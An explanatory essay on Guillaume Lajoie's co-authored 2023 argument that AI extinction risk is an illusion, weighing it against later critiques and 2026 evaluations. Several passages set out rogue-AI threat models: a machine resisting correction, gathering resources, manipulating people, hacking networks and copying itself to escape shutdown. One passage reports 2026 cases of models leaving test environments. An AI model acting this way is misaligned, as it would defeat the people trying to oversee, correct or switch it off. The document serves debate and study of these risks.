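# Guillaume Lajoie and the argument that AI's existential risk is an illusion

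## Who Guillaume Lajoie is and what prompted the essay

Guillaume Lajoie is an applied mathematician and computational neuroscientist at Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. In July 2023 he and three colleagues, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, published the essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that a superintelligent machine with goals of its own is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that making this risk a global priority would draw attention and money away from harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as mass surveillance and disinformation.

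Lajoie is the third of four authors listed on the essay. They write as "we" throughout and do not mark who drafted which part. Readers can therefore tell what the four were willing to publish together, but not what Lajoie would have written on his own or how strongly he holds each claim.

### Career and research

Lajoie earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in mathematics at the University of Ottawa, then a doctorate in applied mathematics at the University of Washington in Seattle, according to *Guillaume Lajoie*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds one of his chairs. He finished the doctorate in 2013 under Eric Shea-Brown. His thesis was titled *On driven neural assemblies: synchrony, chaos and entropy*, according to *Guillaume Lajoie, Ph.D*, an entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of neuroscientists.

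Lajoie has stayed fairly close to the subject of that title. A "driven" network of neurons is one that receives a signal from outside, as the visual parts of the brain do from the eyes. Such a network can be chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that two runs that start almost identically soon drift apart. The puzzle is how the network carries information reliably if the same input can set off different patterns of activity on different occasions. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how varied the patterns are, and synchrony is the degree to which activity lines up in time.

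Lajoie held postdoctoral posts at the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization in Germany and at the University of Washington's Institute for Neuroengineering, according to an older Mila biography. By 2018 he had a research scholarship from Quebec's public fund for health research. CIFAR gave him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2021 and renewed it in 2025. In January 2022 the federal government gave him a Canada Research Chair in neural computation and interfacing. Mila's *Professor Guillaume Lajoie appointed Canada Research Chair* links this chair mainly to work on stimulating the nervous system for medical purposes. He was an assistant professor then and had become an associate professor by the time the essay came out.

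"Interfacing" here means connecting electronics to the nervous system. A brain-machine interface may read the activity of neurons, stimulate them with small pulses of current, or do both. Good stimulation settings are hard to find because an implant may have many electrodes, each of which can deliver pulses of different strengths at different times, and nobody can try every combination on a patient. In a 2020 paper, Lajoie and several co-authors worked on one approach, Bayesian optimisation, in which a program statistically estimates how the body will respond to each setting, tries a promising one, and uses the result to revise its estimates. Better ways of finding these settings could eventually help people recover movement after a stroke or an injury.

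He also uses interfaces to study how the brain learns. Researchers can't say exactly which neurons produce an arm movement, but when a person moves a cursor through an interface, the experimenters have written the rule that turns neural activity into motion. They therefore know what the brain has to learn, and they can change the rule and watch it learn again. Lajoie (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that he and his collaborators had studied decoders that adapt to the user, which he compared to training wheels, and found that this help changes how the brain comes to represent the task. Another project from the same year, a decoder called POSSM, is designed to read neural activity fast enough for live use while still working on new subjects and even new species.

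The other half of his research concerns artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, and each half informs the other. In one study listed on his Mila profile, the researchers built a network in which each artificial neuron could adjust its own response to its inputs, as real neurons do. The network coped better with noise than one whose neurons could not adjust this way. It also developed coding strategies seen in living cells, such as adjusting sensitivity to the range of the incoming signal, although no one had designed it to do so.

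Lajoie's expertise bears quite directly on some of the essay, since a person who studies how networks learn is well placed to judge what the AI of 2023 could and couldn't do. But the essay's argument against extinction relies more on evolutionary biology, supply chains and how governments set priorities, which aren't the fields he made his career in. He does have a standing interest in the ethics of his own area. He has sat on a task force on the ethics of "neuro-AI" at UNIQUE, a Quebec research network, and CIFAR describes him as active in efforts to develop AI responsibly.

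### The co-authors and the Google connection

Blake Richards, the first author, is an associate professor of computer science and neuroscience at McGill University and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila. Dhanya Sridhar is an assistant professor of computer science at Université de Montréal and also holds a CIFAR chair at Mila. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the only one of the four from outside Montreal's universities, came to Google from Microsoft. The author note published with the essay describes him as a vice president and fellow at Google Research, leading an organisation that worked on basic research, products and infrastructure for AI.

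A year before the joint essay, Agüera y Arcas argued in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that statistics can amount to understanding, so language models shouldn't be dismissed as "just statistics". He and his co-authors keep some of this view in the joint essay, where they grant that the models of 2023 arguably had a form of intelligence. Their doubts about extinction therefore don't depend on thinking AI is stupid.

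Lajoie is also affiliated with Google, though it is harder to tell when that began. The 2023 author note gives only his posts at the university and at Mila. CIFAR records a Google Research Faculty Award in 2020, which is a grant rather than a job. In October 2024, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) listed Lajoie, Richards and Agüera y Arcas under Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, which Agüera y Arcas founded. Lajoie's current Mila profile, *Guillaume Lajoie*, lists him as a visiting researcher at Google, and in December 2025 he placed himself with the same team in a post about its work. The affiliation therefore began by October 2024, but none of these records shows that he had it when the essay appeared.

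The 2024 paper is a fair example of the three's work together. It deals with games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any single round by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Ordinary learning programs treat the other player as part of a fixed environment, and they tend to end up betraying each other. Meulemans and colleagues gave their agents a memory that spans many successive games, so that an agent could detect how its partner was changing with experience. They also derived a training rule that credits an agent's moves for their effect on what the partner learns later. Agents trained this way came to cooperate. The essay's authors had already predicted that AI and humanity would more likely come to depend on each other than compete, so their interest in the subject is understandable, although cooperation between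 programs in a simple game is weak evidence for that prediction.

A Google vice president helped write the essay, which may be a reason to discount it a little, since a company that sells AI gains when people worry less about it. But knowing who employs an author doesn't settle much here, because there were possible commercial motives on both sides. The chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's own AI laboratory, signed the warning that the essay attacks. And in The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, an AI researcher argued that the industry had commercial reasons to stoke fear.

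### The letters of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within months, the debate over whether AI might destroy humanity had spread from specialists to newspapers and governments, due in large part to two public appeals.

The first came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter urged AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. DT Next's *The true threat of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted a six-month pause. Their concerns went beyond extinction, and they asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", a line also quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

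On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the second appeal, a single sentence signed by more than 350 executives, researchers and academics. They declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had announced that month that he was leaving Google, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lajoie and his co-authors were responding more to this statement than to the pause letter.

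They were not the first to do so. On the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself. The essay followed seven weeks later, on 18 July 2023, according to Noema's author page, *Guillaume Lajoie*. The Economist carried a shorter version. Critics were fairly organised by then. A day after the Noema piece, Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* that more than 1,300 people had signed a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity.

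By 2023, researchers who worried about AI had split into two communities. People in AI ethics mostly studied present harms, such as biased decisions and surveillance, while people in AI safety, as the debate used the term, mostly worried about losing control of more powerful future systems. Richards and his three co-authors complain, among other things, that leaders in AI ethics were conspicuously absent from both of that spring's appeals, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and that the signatories therefore went without those leaders' support and advice.

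This complaint is weaker than it looks, because a missing signature may mean either that nobody asked for it or that the person read the text and refused. The essay's four authors don't say which they have in mind. Lazar and his co-authors published their objections the same day, which suggests that at least some critics stayed away because they disagreed. The four also fault many people in AI ethics for dismissing progress in AI altogether, and they find the split between the two communities odd, since both want to reduce the technology's risks.

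### Existential risk, rogue AI and superintelligence

The quarrel is easier to follow with three terms fixed, because people on both sides used them loosely. The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on each side treating "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The complaint about loose language nevertheless covers believers and sceptics alike.)

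In this debate, *existential risk* mainly means the risk of human extinction. Some philosophers also use it for a permanent collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues recommend the narrower sense because most of the argument about AI is about extinction, and the essay mostly uses that sense too. Someone who thinks AI might leave a small group in permanent control of everyone else, without anyone dying, is worried about an existential risk in the wider sense and could accept nearly all of the essay's arguments about extinction.

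A *rogue AI* is one that pursues goals of its own against human interests. The term doesn't cover an AI that people misuse, say to design a biological weapon, or one that fails, say by misreading a radar screen. The standard argument for fearing rogue AI, as Swoboda and colleagues lay it out, starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want from a machine. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, it will have reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If it can also improve its own design, it may quickly become far more capable than people. When people notice that the goal was wrong and try to correct it, the machine will have reason to resist and may well be able to.

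Lajoie and his co-authors argue only against this scenario. They accept that accidents and misuse of AI could kill many people, potentially millions, and they think a flawed, fairly unintelligent system connected to nuclear weapons is more likely to cause such deaths than a brilliant one. They object to the words "global priority", which they take to mean one of society's very highest priorities, on a level with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. But they don't claim that extinction by a rogue AI is impossible, and they don't want research on it to end.

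The essay defines *superintelligence* as an AI that is generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, a working definition the authors adopt with some reluctance. They doubt that a score on a set of tasks can capture human intelligence, which comes in many forms, and they note that AI researchers disagreed about whether superintelligence was possible. They also point out that the models of 2023 were easy to fool, made up facts and sometimes failed at basic reasoning about cause and effect. For the sake of argument, they then set their doubts aside and suppose that progress fixes these faults and a superintelligence arrives. They ask what such a system would still need before it could kill everyone.

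## The case that a rogue AI is unlikely to cause extinction

Richards and colleagues grant that a superintelligence might arrive, but they think a common reason for fearing one, that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, gets evolution wrong. They go through the ways in which species do cause extinctions, argue that AI can't use any of them today, and conclude that people would have plenty of notice before it could. They call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, though "not an impossibility", and don't give a probability.

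### Intelligence and extinction

In the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this was one cause of a mass extinction that wiped out about three-quarters of all species. Lajoie and his co-authors point out that many of the victims were probably more intelligent than plants. They add that species depend on one another in a web, with no dominant species at the top, and that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between them.

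The plants show that a species can destroy others without intelligence, but not that intelligence is no help. Lajoie and his co-authors also count cases a little oddly. They write in brackets that they know of no nonhuman species that wiped out a less intelligent one, and then that there are "many instances" of the reverse, of which they give one. These claims are consistent, but together they would make intelligence a handicap in every species except humans, which is hard to believe. More likely, they judge the two kinds of case by different standards. The Devonian plants were a large part of the living world, not a single species, and they affected other species through the air over millions of years. By a standard that loose, it should also be easy to find examples of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. Cats, for instance, helped to wipe out small flightless birds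 on islands, although people had brought the cats there.

The human exception also matters more than Lajoie and his coauthors acknowledge. Most animals differ fairly little in intelligence, so teeth, poison or fast breeding usually decide which of them survives. Humans are far more intelligent than any other animal, and they have exterminated a great many species, often as a side effect of pursuing something else. California lost its grizzly bears after settlers took over the land and shot the animals that threatened their livestock. Humans are a closer precedent than Devonian plants for the arrival of something far more capable than everything around it.

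The authors could reply that people destroyed those species by hunting them or taking their land, and that an AI would also need a means of killing people. That's a fair answer, but it means the argument about species adds little. The standard case for fearing rogue AI is that a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction, which doesn't depend on any general rule about intelligent species. The most important part of the essay is therefore its discussion of whether the machine could get the means to kill everyone.

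### Why AI needs people

Lajoie and his co-authors argue that one species destroys another by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its climate or habitat. They find that AI does none of these things.

They give most attention to resources. AI couldn't keep running without the energy, raw materials, chips and networks that people supply. A superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needs us, as we need plants for oxygen, and try to preserve humanity. They therefore expect mutualism, a relationship in which both sides benefit, rather than conflict. They concede that in a fully automated economy, where machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, power-plant construction, cable-laying and logistics, a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous and kill them.

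The comparison with oxygen is only partly reassuring. Humans know they need plants, but they have still cleared forests and driven plant species extinct, because they don't need all of them. A machine might likewise need only some people, and keep them under conditions it chose. This wouldn't be extinction, so it doesn't refute the essay, but it would be a catastrophe under the wider view of existential risk.

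A more damaging objection is that the dependence may be temporary. An AI that had its own goals and needed people for now would have reason to stay on good terms with them, but also to help build the machines that would replace them. It might not have to do much, because companies want to automate mines and factories anyway. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe two further sources of conflict in *AI Survival Stories*. AI runs on scarce physical resources, and more capable systems will tend to use more of them, so the competition that was absent in 2023 could begin later. People also intend to stay in control of AI, and an AI may resist this even if it is otherwise indifferent to us.

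Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that AI development would stop at indifferent machines. If a laboratory built an AI that left the Earth without harming anyone, its engineers would try to build another that they could use. The selection acting on AI comes largely from what developers want and will pay for. This is quite unlike the natural selection that shaped flowers and bees, so the biology of mutualism may not apply to AI.

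Lajoie and his co-authors could accept much of this without changing their conclusion, which is only that extinction shouldn't be a top priority now. "Temporary" might mean many decades. They expect robotics to lag far behind software, because anyone can copy a program almost instantly and computing power grows exponentially, while mines and factories have neither advantage.

AI's need for people is decent evidence that a rogue AI won't kill everyone soon, but much weaker evidence about the century after that. Lajoie and his co-authors write that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts of AI reach further ahead. They use this to argue against planning for extinction, but it counts equally against being confident that extinction won't happen.

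### Weapons, the environment and manipulation

Lajoie and his co-authors argue that AI can't physically hunt people. They grant that a superintelligence could kill large numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, and they say everyone should try to stop any government that is building such systems.

Lajoie and his co-authors discuss environmental harm mostly in terms of carbon. AI's emissions in 2023 were tiny next to those of computing as a whole, let alone construction and transport, which together produce more than a third of the world's carbon emissions. They expect AI to become more efficient and to help with clean power. But this is a narrow reading of the danger, because an AI that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would ruin our habitat while emitting hardly any carbon. Their better argument is that people build the data centres, so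 people can decide how far AI's infrastructure expands.

That answer assumes people would refuse to build what a rogue AI needed. Lajoie and his co-authors consider whether an AI could manipulate people into building its power plants or using weapons on its behalf. They advise working on the manipulation that already exists, such as scams that use AI and chatbots' convincing falsehoods. Organisations already train people to spot phishing emails and build software to block them, and the authors want similar investment in AI literacy and in tools against machine manipulation. They think guessing at a superintelligence's tactics may be interesting but offers no concrete measures.

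This is sensible policy but a weak reply. Training people to spot scams can protect most of them most of the time, but a superintelligence might need to win over only a few people in the right jobs. It might not have to deceive them much, because it could pay them. Contractors build data centres for money without asking what the customer ultimately wants.

### The argument from checkpoints

The essay's word for these obstacles is checkpoints, meaning developments that must come before AI could cause extinction and at which people could notice and intervene. It names three main ones:

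- the automation of supply chains, where each major step towards a fully automated economy counts as a checkpoint;
- the building of autonomous weapons capable of mass killing;
- the expansion of the power supply and data centres that AI runs on.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the institute behind the 2023 pause letter, turn this into a formal argument and cite the essay as its more elaborate source. They argue on the critics' behalf that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, each giving humans an opportunity to intervene, so humans can prevent the threat by deciding well at those points. Their list also includes the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, which they take from the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the option of switching it off, which they take from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They say they are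 reconstructing a line of thought and don't attribute every premise to any one critic.

The essay makes a more modest claim than the formal version. Richards and his co-authors describe checkpoints as red flags that would help people see when the risk had become pressing. A red flag can do that even if nobody is sure they could stop what comes next, but it has to appear early enough and people have to recognise it.

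Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives are nearly worthless, because it would be more capable than proponents of the argument assume. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion with persuasive fakes, and break into military networks through flaws nobody else had found, so it wouldn't need anyone to give it weapons. It could also copy itself to many places and become so embedded in power grids and banking that switching it off would cause chaos.

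Swoboda and colleagues say that a superintelligence could probably acquire resources without human help, but most of their examples depend on people who trade with it, believe it or run the systems it has hacked. This gives Lajoie and his co-authors a reasonable reply to part of the objection. Even a superintelligence that can hack any system needs people or machines at the smelter to produce copper, so if it killed everyone before automating the economy, it would cut off its own supplies. That is a reason for it to wait, but the essay's argument requires a reason for it never to act. The reply also doesn't cover a machine that miscalculates, or one whose goal doesn't require it to survive for long.

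Swoboda and colleagues consider checkpoints before superintelligence more promising, but these work only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent it. Recognising the danger is difficult because models can gain new abilities unexpectedly, and because the tools for explaining their inner workings sometimes produce plausible but wrong explanations. Cooperating is difficult because competitors profit from continuing, and no leading laboratory paused after the 2023 letter.

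The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. Lajoie and his co-authors thought that no serious risk of extinction was in sight that year, and many people in the laboratories may have agreed. A company might ignore a warning it thinks is false and still respond to one it believes. By 2026 the companies had warnings of their own to respond to.

### The checkpoints in 2026

The essay has held up well on the physical economy. As of late 2026, nobody runs anything close to the fully automated economy it describes. People still mine and ship materials and build power stations and chip factories, and an AI that killed them all would soon stop working.

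The expansion of data centres supports the essay's argument less well. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, listed $500 billion of deals for computing power among his complaints about the AI company Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that such deals were ordinary business. This is probably true, but it makes the checkpoint harder to rely on. People do control how much AI infrastructure they build, as the essay says, but they decide one profitable contract at a time, and no single contract gives them an obvious reason to stop.

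The essay also leaves out a closely watched checkpoint, the automation of AI research. If models can do most of the work of building better models, the long road its argument relies on could become much shorter, perhaps in robotics too. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

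According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests of automated research had also stopped being informative, because the models had reached the top of the scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case for low risk with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The limitations it lists include that the models may have such capabilities after all, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

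Three METR researchers reviewed the part about misalignment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

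This verdict gives Lajoie and his co-authors some support, since outside evaluators who worry about AI professionally still found the danger low three years after the essay. But the evaluators' reason was that AI systems had limited ability, which protects people only until the systems improve. Lajoie and his co-authors had already set that limit aside when they granted a superintelligence for the sake of argument.

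Later evidence casts doubt on the essay's claim that we "will know in advance" when the risk is becoming credible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Nearly four months later, evaluators with unusual access to private data still could not be sure whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was even less clear-cut, because much of the important evidence had several plausible readings and Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from the public.

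A defender of the essay could fairly say that an automated mine is much easier to see than an ability inside a model, and the physical checkpoints probably will be visible. But if AI research speeds up first, people may have less time between checkpoints than the authors had in mind.

Recognising a warning helps only if people act on it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI clearly caused it, and if no easy adjustment would have prevented it. Otherwise, they expect people to blame human error or fix the one fault and carry on. In 2026 AI developers reported that models had left test environments and entered real outside systems, as in the cases covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic initially told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration and not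 misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz. Its initial explanation closely matches the reaction that Cappelen and colleagues expected.

Even so, the warnings had some effect. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

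These responses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the 2023 refusal, since people inside the industry did react to warning signs, and some made sacrifices to do so. But the responses fall well short of the intervention that the checkpoints argument depends on. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his November plan is a proposal for legislation. Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility.

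## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

The essay's second argument, the distraction claim, is that making extinction risk a priority takes attention and resources from present harms. Lajoie and his co-authors need this argument because people often prepare for unlikely disasters. Even if a rogue AI is as unlikely to kill everyone as the essay claims, warning about it might do no harm.

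Richards and colleagues object only to making extinction a global priority. They expect some research on extinction risk to help soon, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour that a model develops without any engineer intending it. They assume that most people who warn of extinction are sincere and haven't considered the side effects.

### How extinction might crowd out other risks

The argument starts from the fact that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, funders have limited money, and researchers can't study every danger at once. Public attention is also limited, and it tends to gather around a few subjects because people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Lajoie and his co-authors think extinction is so severe that it could distort the whole discussion. This would take attention and resources from work on privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions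 and AI's effects on workers, and from problems outside AI, such as climate change and migration crises.

In a September 2023 interview, Richards said that a politician who hears a long list of AI risks will remember only a few of them, and will certainly remember extinction. He said extinction then takes up a "slot" that could have gone to a warning against using biased models in mortgage decisions.

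Lajoie and his co-authors also worry that rules aimed at existential risk could do damage even if nobody forgot about present harms. Their main example is limits on open release, which means publishing a model or its training data for anyone to use. Such limits make sense if the aim is to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control, since nobody can recall a widely copied model. But outsiders need access to check a model for bias, and small companies need it to compete with large ones, so the same limits could reduce transparency and help monopolies. Another example is requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about how their work might add to existential risk, which could take time from asking whether their results are reproducible or whether their models amplify social biases.

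This part of the argument is more convincing than the part about memory because it identifies a real conflict between two policies. But some limits on open release would also reduce present harms, since people already use openly released models for scams and fake sexual images. Other rules address both present harms and extinction risk with little conflict. Lajoie and his co-authors themselves expect wide agreement that autonomous AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command.

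### Pascal's wager and the missing probability

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving would last forever. Lajoie and his co-authors see the same reasoning in the view that we must prepare for extinction, however unlikely, because it would be so terrible. People often weigh a risk by multiplying how bad it is by how probable it is. If the badness is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so extinction outranks every ordinary problem before anyone has looked at the evidence.

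They are right about infinity, but extinction doesn't have to count as infinitely bad. As an illustration, a 1% chance of killing all of the about 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is easily enough to compete with pandemics for attention. A 0.001% chance amounts to 80,000, so many other problems might come first, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight.

The dispute then depends on the probability, and the essay's "extremely unlikely" could mean almost any of these numbers. People who worry about extinction mostly aren't relying on tiny chances. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Researchers may have no good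 basis for that number, but someone who believes it isn't making Pascal's argument.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was criticising a *Nature* editorial that made a similar argument to the essay's. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100, the same two figures as in the illustration above (0.001% and 1%). The gap shows why a claim that a disaster is extremely unlikely needs to be justified.

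Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. But this is a standard for when to take a danger seriously, and Lajoie and his co-authors could say they already take this one seriously by supporting some research. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. That is a good reason not to let a company impose the risk on everyone else, but a poor reason to rank the risk with pandemics.

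The arithmetic also omits future generations who would never be born, whom some people count. If there would have been 8 trillion of them, even the 0.001% chance amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives. But expected deaths don't measure how much a given effort would reduce a problem. Lajoie and his co-authors think planning around distant forecasts is impractical. If they're right, extra money might achieve little even if the chance of extinction were 5%.

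They also suspect that most AI researchers don't really believe the danger is close. They argue that researchers who did would want to stop all AI research, outlaw the chips it runs on or bomb data centres, and that most researchers don't want this. But a person can take a 1% chance of extinction very seriously and still think that bombing data centres would start a war, or that AI's benefits justify going on carefully. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 asked for ways to slow down, as such a person might.

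The essay also compares extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which could end humanity but gets relatively little money because it is so improbable. The comparison supports the essay's argument only if the two probabilities are similar. Astronomers can count craters and track the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, so they have good grounds for calling a major strike rare. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Asteroid defence is also an odd example of a distraction, since NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit, and this did no obvious harm to climate policy. Lajoie and his co-authors could fairly answer that it did no harm because nobody made asteroids a global priority.

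### Why the harm would run only one way

Lajoie and his co-authors write that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known risks, and add, "The converse is not true." They don't explain why. If attention is finite, any attention given to mortgage bias is unavailable for extinction risk, so the converse should also be true.

They might mean that neglecting a negligible risk does little harm. But that assumes the risk is negligible, which the two sides dispute. A better defence, and one researchers can test, is that extinction is frightening enough to stop people thinking about other subjects, while a rule about mortgages isn't.

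The essay also hints that work on present harms protects against extinction anyway, since attending to probable harms may prevent improbable ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) partly supports this by arguing that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, disinformation could lead governments to misread each other during a nuclear crisis.

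Research motivated by fear of extinction can also help with present harms. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, is an example. If engineers could see why a model makes up facts, they might also be able to see whether it was hiding its aims. A funder who pays for this research out of fear of extinction is therefore also paying for work against misinformation. Lajoie and his co-authors accept the same point about research on manipulation, which makes it harder to defend the claim that the benefits run only one way.

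Work on present harms and work on extinction risk overlap only partly. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction claim, note that removing biased and toxic material from training data could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction. There are therefore some real trade-offs, but they can hurt work on either problem.

### How the public responds to the warnings

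Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in 2024 with three online experiments involving 10,800 people in total, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

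The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller increase wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third experiment, participants also thought immediate harms were considerably more likely than existential ones, which is some evidence against the idea that concern about extinction displaces all other concerns.

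One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within chance. The drop in the second experiment was probably noise, but a defender of the essay could reasonably want it checked again.

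A bigger limitation is that the experiments used rating scales, which let a participant give every risk a ten, while a politician with one hour for AI has to choose. The distraction claim is about that kind of scarcity. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through months of news coverage, and the experiments didn't sample legislators or funders. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, which is more cautious than the paper's title and closer to what the experiments can support.

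Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Overall, jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth.

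These researchers are campaigners who take extinction seriously, and the result supports the change of strategy they recommend. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also distort the average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Choosing the best of four messages in a survey doesn't show that anyone would sign a petition.

Still, if extinction is such a weak message, it's hard to see how it could distract the public from concerns about jobs and children. The study weakens the distraction claim but tends to support the essay's practical advice. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise, then use the resulting pressure to win safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which might also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that the effort could stop at shallow measures, such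 as parental controls for chatbots. The essay's hope that work on present harms will also deal with extinction risk faces the same problem.

### Legislators and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms. Warnings that have little effect on the public might still take up ministers' time, however, and the review leaves open their effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention, which Lajoie and his co-authors care about most.

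Swoboda and colleagues do discuss institutions, but much of their reply addresses a different argument from Lajoie's. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for it. Lajoie and his co-authors rely mainly on the effect on politicians and the general premise that attention is scarce. The reply that ChatGPT probably caused the investment boom, for example, doesn't affect their argument.

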